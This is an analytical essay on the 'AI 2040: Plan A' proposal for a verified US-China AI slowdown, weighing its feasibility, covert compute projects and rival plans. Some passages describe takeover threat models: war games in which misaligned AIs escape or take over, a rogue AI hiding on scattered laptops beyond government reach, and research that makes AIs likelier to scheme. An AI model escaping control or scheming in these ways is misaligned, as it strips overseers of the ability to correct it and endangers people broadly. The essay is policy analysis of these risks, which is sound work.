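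AI 2040: Plan A has been tested a little in war games. Its authors have run about 100 games in which players act as governments, companies and AIs. In about ten of these, the United States and China had already informally agreed to something like Plan A, and those games went much better on average. But ten games is a small sample, the plan's own authors ran them, and they skipped the difficult step of getting both governments interested. In roughly two games, governments limited compute without making research transparent. The governments learned little about alignment, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

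### Whether the plan would prevent concentration of power

Plan A is stronger on transparency than anything companies have offered so far. A company can publish the values it wants its models to have and then train them differently. If it also had to publish its training logs, outsiders could check for this. For example, Kokotajlo mentions evidence that Claude is more likely to recommend a job if the employer is Anthropic. With the logs, anyone could look for signs that Anthropic had trained this bias deliberately.

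The slowdown would also keep a lead of a few months from becoming decisive. The citizens' dividend would spread some economic power, and honest AI advisers could help voters notice when they were losing influence.

The plan offers much less protection against a president who wants to be a dictator. Kokotajlo has said that public scrutiny would not be enough to stop one. He has suggested that the Supreme Court or a congressional committee could oversee a president's decisions about AI, but he describes his ideas on domestic regulation as tentative. In one war game, the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Transparency might not prevent this, because citizens who learned from the training logs that the army's AIs would obey the president in every circumstance could still have no way to disarm them.

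Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours it was "totally false" that the powers the plan gives governments would make dictatorship more likely. He is probably right when the plan is compared with a race, but he doesn't claim that power would be less concentrated than it is today. A better version of the plan would require legislators to set rules for military AI before the army used it to replace many of the soldiers who could refuse an illegal order.

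Some of the technology in the scenario could help either voters or authoritarian rulers. Reliable lie detectors appear in the mid-2030s, and voters press politicians to use them. "AI 2040: Plan A" acknowledges that rulers could instead use them to find whistleblowers. Kokotajlo opposes banning lie detectors because he thinks a secret government project might build them anyway, leaving only the powerful with access.

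### Misuse, war and work

Kokotajlo calls his answer on misuse "perhaps even less satisfying" than his others. Models would refuse dangerous requests, companies would keep weights private so that terrorists couldn't remove the refusals, and governments would invest heavily in defences. He thinks defenders with better AI and more money can beat most attackers, but he is less sure about biological weapons.

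The plan's other measures could make misuse easier. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that people could use published research to make existing open-weight models dangerous. Spreading AI would also leave more companies, in more countries, with weights worth stealing. A stronger version of the plan would name the health agencies and DNA suppliers that had to act, and have them finish before AI matched top experts.

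Plan A does more to prevent war. A country that can read American research and train similar models has less reason to attack before it is too late. If the deal failed, the two powers could fight over data centres in Mongolia and Canada without bombing each other's cities, though Kokotajlo admits that such a fight could still escalate.

The dividend would replace people's wages but not the bargaining power they had when others needed their work. In the scenario, almost everyone is rich, and 92% of Americans depend on a payment that politicians could cut. Kokotajlo hopes that better-informed voters would protect it. That may work while elections still decide who governs, so the dividend's safety depends on the plan's protection against dictators, which is weak.

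Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) asks what it would take to tell our children honestly that "we rose to the occasion". The plan meets BlueDot's optional criterion of offering a future worth wanting, at least for readers who value abundance, though Kokotajlo himself expects the period to be "bewildering and scary". Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan might fail on its own terms and that pursuing it would destroy things the critic cares about. BlueDot's main criteria cover the first objection much better than the second, which the military test of acceptability would cover.

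The plan leaves some questions about a good future to superintelligence. For example, the authors want to prevent torture and slavery in space and suggest that superintelligence could help define both. When a commenter objected that such an AI might be bad at philosophy, one author agreed that this was a big concern and wished they had thought about it more carefully.

### Whether the two governments would agree

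The deal would require each government to give up something valuable. American companies would publish their methods, which would let Chinese developers catch up. In return, the deal would preserve America's lead in compute. Kokotajlo doesn't expect companies to share their secrets voluntarily, but he thinks both governments could force them to.

Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side, so they would have little interest in a deal. They might change their minds after more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, or if they realised they weren't going to catch up. American leaders are more likely to worry about losing control of AI, but they also have a lead to protect. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States would be harder to persuade.

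Opinion can change quickly in a crisis. In the war games, the United States and China sometimes agreed to shut down AI altogether, though usually after a dangerous AI had escaped. Kokotajlo also points out that the Trump administration went from opposing almost all AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of one of Anthropic's models. The autumn talks between Washington and Beijing are another small step, but Plan A would require both to accept inspections and limits that neither has offered.

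The plan's schedule is hard to reconcile with its author's forecast. Kokotajlo thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, but the governments in the scenario don't make their deal until 2029. If his forecast is right, the deal has about an even chance of coming too late to prevent that automation, which is its purpose.

Regulating American companies first would help. The researcher Richard Ngo has argued that domestic concerns might influence AI policy more than rivalry with China. Kokotajlo largely agrees and thinks the plan was "too DC-brained" because it assumed that the United States couldn't regulate its companies until China did the same. He now wishes the scenario had begun with American regulation. China might also take an American offer more seriously if the United States had already made some sacrifices.

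Among other things, he suggests requiring leading companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which he thinks now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. China might catch up a little, but its developers copy so much from American companies that they would slow down too. Officials could enforce such a rule without understanding each experiment, so it looks much more feasible than the full deal.

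A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thinks "AI 2040: Plan A" overlooks another political possibility, that the US government takes over the AI companies. A president who thought superintelligence was dangerous enough to require a deal with China would hardly leave it to private companies, and taking them over might be popular. If that happened, the plan would lose many of the competing companies it relies on to spread power.

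Better technology might eventually make the deal easier to enforce, but according to the blog Bayesian Investor, AI will probably be weak at enforcing agreements when Plan A first needs it. The first inspections would therefore have to rely on simpler methods. Kokotajlo wants engineers to start building verification devices now and companies to set up divisions for this work. He also wants governments to track chips, because smuggling could leave China's leaders unable to account for all the chips in their country even if they wanted a deal.

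### What the authors' odds mean

80,000 Hours reports that the authors' guesses at the chance that governments will adopt Plan A, or something like it, range from 5% to 20%. This range reflects disagreement among the authors and is not a margin of error. Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare.

If the world has a 5% to 20% chance of following something like Plan A, and the plan has an 85% chance of avoiding total catastrophe, then the chance of both is between 4.25% (0.05 × 0.85) and 17% (0.20 × 0.85).

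The product is not humanity's overall chance of a good future. It leaves out the chance of avoiding catastrophe in other ways, for example because alignment turns out to be easy or governments choose a shutdown. It also counts every outcome short of total catastrophe as a success, which might include a fairly comfortable dictatorship. "Something like Plan A" might also be a weaker deal with a risk higher than 15%.

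The formula for combining feasibility and sufficiency gives a better idea of whether the plan is worth pursuing. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe without Plan A is 30% (an invented figure), and the chance of adoption is 10%. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 35.5%. If campaigners raised the chance of adoption to 15%, the overall chance would rise by almost three percentage points, to about 38.3%, even though the plan would still probably not be adopted. This assumes that a failed campaign would do no harm.

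### Outsiders, covert projects and cheaper algorithms

The deal starts with two countries but has to expand. In the scenario, it grows over a year or two into a "Consortium" of most major countries, including all those with significant AI programmes or important parts of the chip supply chain. Each country still regulates its own companies. Kokotajlo admits that the authors "sort of handwave" over how the members negotiate and how much power each gets. He thinks countries and companies that catch up later would probably get "roped in too, one way or another".

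AI 2040: Plan A examines covert projects in much more detail. It describes a scenario in which China's government hides a data centre beneath a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips. It estimates that a well-run Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

Kokotajlo thinks a hidden project would have too few chips to beat the open projects. If it could build superintelligence in two years with so few, he argues, the big data centres could do it in a few months, so anyone who fears covert projects should fear today's race even more.

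This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't show that a long slowdown is safe, because the open projects would deliberately hold back. Suppose a covert project starts in 2029 and needs six years. Unless somebody found it, it would build superintelligence in 2035, five years before the Consortium. Kokotajlo proposes letting the open projects advance just fast enough to stay ahead. How slowly the world can go therefore depends on how many chips a country can hide. The hidden project would also benefit from published research. Kokotajlo claims only that it wouldn't be much of a threat for a couple of years, and he expects it to become dangerous over decades.

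More efficient algorithms would be harder to contain. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to find and publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make inspections of large data centres nearly useless. The commenter would make it a crime to share advanced AI research with people who lack security clearance. Kokotajlo is open to stricter limits if they have political support, but worries that they would make it harder for the public to judge risks. Another commenter notes that if only the American and Chinese governments knew the method, each could use it secretly.

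Plan A tries to slow the search for better algorithms. It relies partly on companies spending less on research if they have to give the results away. But researchers like to publish, and the first company to use an idea may still profit from it. Romeo Dean, a co-author, has conceded that most of the slowdown will have to come from regulators.

Another critic in the same discussion imagines how that could go wrong. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI slightly smarter, and its regulator approves. American officials receive complaints about it, along with many others about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time they start talks with India, several companies have copied the method. Months later there are signs that the method makes AIs more likely to scheme, and the president has to decide whether to threaten other countries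 over a slightly higher test score. The critic doubts that regulators could slow progress to less than half its normal speed this way.

The invented story shows a real weakness in what the plan covers. Inspectors can count chips, but regulators would have to recognise a dangerous idea before anyone knew what it could do. If regulators often failed, the Consortium would have to limit compute more strictly, as Davidson suggests.

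A rogue AI that has already escaped might also be beyond the deal's reach. Three or four of the war games ended with one hiding on scattered laptops while governments shut down the large data centres. It had too little compute to do much research, but the players ran out of time before finding out whether the police would catch it.

### Plans B, C, D and S

AI 2040: Plan A comes with short scenarios for four other plans. In Plan D, the default, American companies race at full speed and governments put AI in charge of more and more military work. In Plan C, the United States uses its lead over China, perhaps a few months, for extra safety work. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI to make the lead last longer. In Plan S, governments ban new AI models but let people keep using existing ones.

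The judgements in the table are rough, and only the odds for Plan A come from its authors.

| Plan | Sufficient? | Feasible? | Encompassing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About a 15% chance of total catastrophe, with weak protection against dictators and bioweapons | 5–20% chance of adoption | Covers most compute, but depends on regulators to catch cheaper algorithms |
| B: hinder rivals | Only if the extra time is enough and China doesn't start a war | The United States could begin alone, but China could retaliate | Restrains China by force, with no agreed limits for anyone else |
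| C: spend the lead on safety | Only if a few months are enough to solve alignment | Fairly likely, since it needs no foreign consent | Covers American companies for as long as they lead |
| D: race | Only if alignment is easy and the winner shares power | Very likely, since nobody has to change course | Assigns almost no safety work to anyone |
| S: shut down | Prevents more dangerous AI while it holds, but needs a safe way to end | Needs at least as much cooperation as A, though it may be more popular | Must reach hidden projects for much longer than A |

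Plans B and C are much easier to start than Plan A, but both leave the safety work to a period that China's progress could cut short. They suit someone who thinks alignment will take only months. Kokotajlo thinks it will probably take more than a year, and that developers will have to stop and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence.

In his team's scenarios for Plans B, C and D, the United States tries to negotiate, but the talks fail because it won't let China verify American compliance. A president who would accept Chinese inspectors could therefore still switch from one of these plans to Plan A, at least before sabotage destroyed what trust there was.

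Plan S is the strongest rival. Kokotajlo says it might be better than Plan A, and that he might switch to it if it proved more feasible and stable. He prefers Plan A mainly because he expects any international deal to break down eventually. If, for illustration, a deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 57% chance of lasting the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, but only an 8% chance of lasting 50 years. Under Plan A, expert-level AIs would work on alignment during those 11 years, whereas under Plan S people would have to manage with the AIs they already have.

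A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests destroying many of the world's AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need, so that a collapse of the deal would be less dangerous. The commenter expects that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would then take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive the deal. Chips and factories are also easier for officials to control than ideas.

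Kokotajlo thinks this could be as good as Plan A or better, but he worries that a covert project with 100,000 chips would be much more powerful in a world where nobody else had advanced AI. The commenter replies that spies would probably find it, that its chips would wear out in about five years, and that a world without a robot industry would give its AI fewer ways to seize power. Neither side has much evidence about how such a project would go.

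They also disagree about what people would do with the extra decades. The commenter hopes the world will become more peaceful and democratic. Another participant wants to use genetic engineering to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that genetic engineering could raise intelligence across the population in less than 40 years, and he isn't sure that cleverer people would be less eager to build superintelligence.

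Dismantling the chip industry looks better than Plan A to a reader who expects alignment to take several decades, because expert-level AIs might never become trustworthy enough to help. A reader who thinks honest AIs could solve alignment within ten years has good reason to prefer Plan A, provided governments would destroy their new data centres if the deal collapsed.
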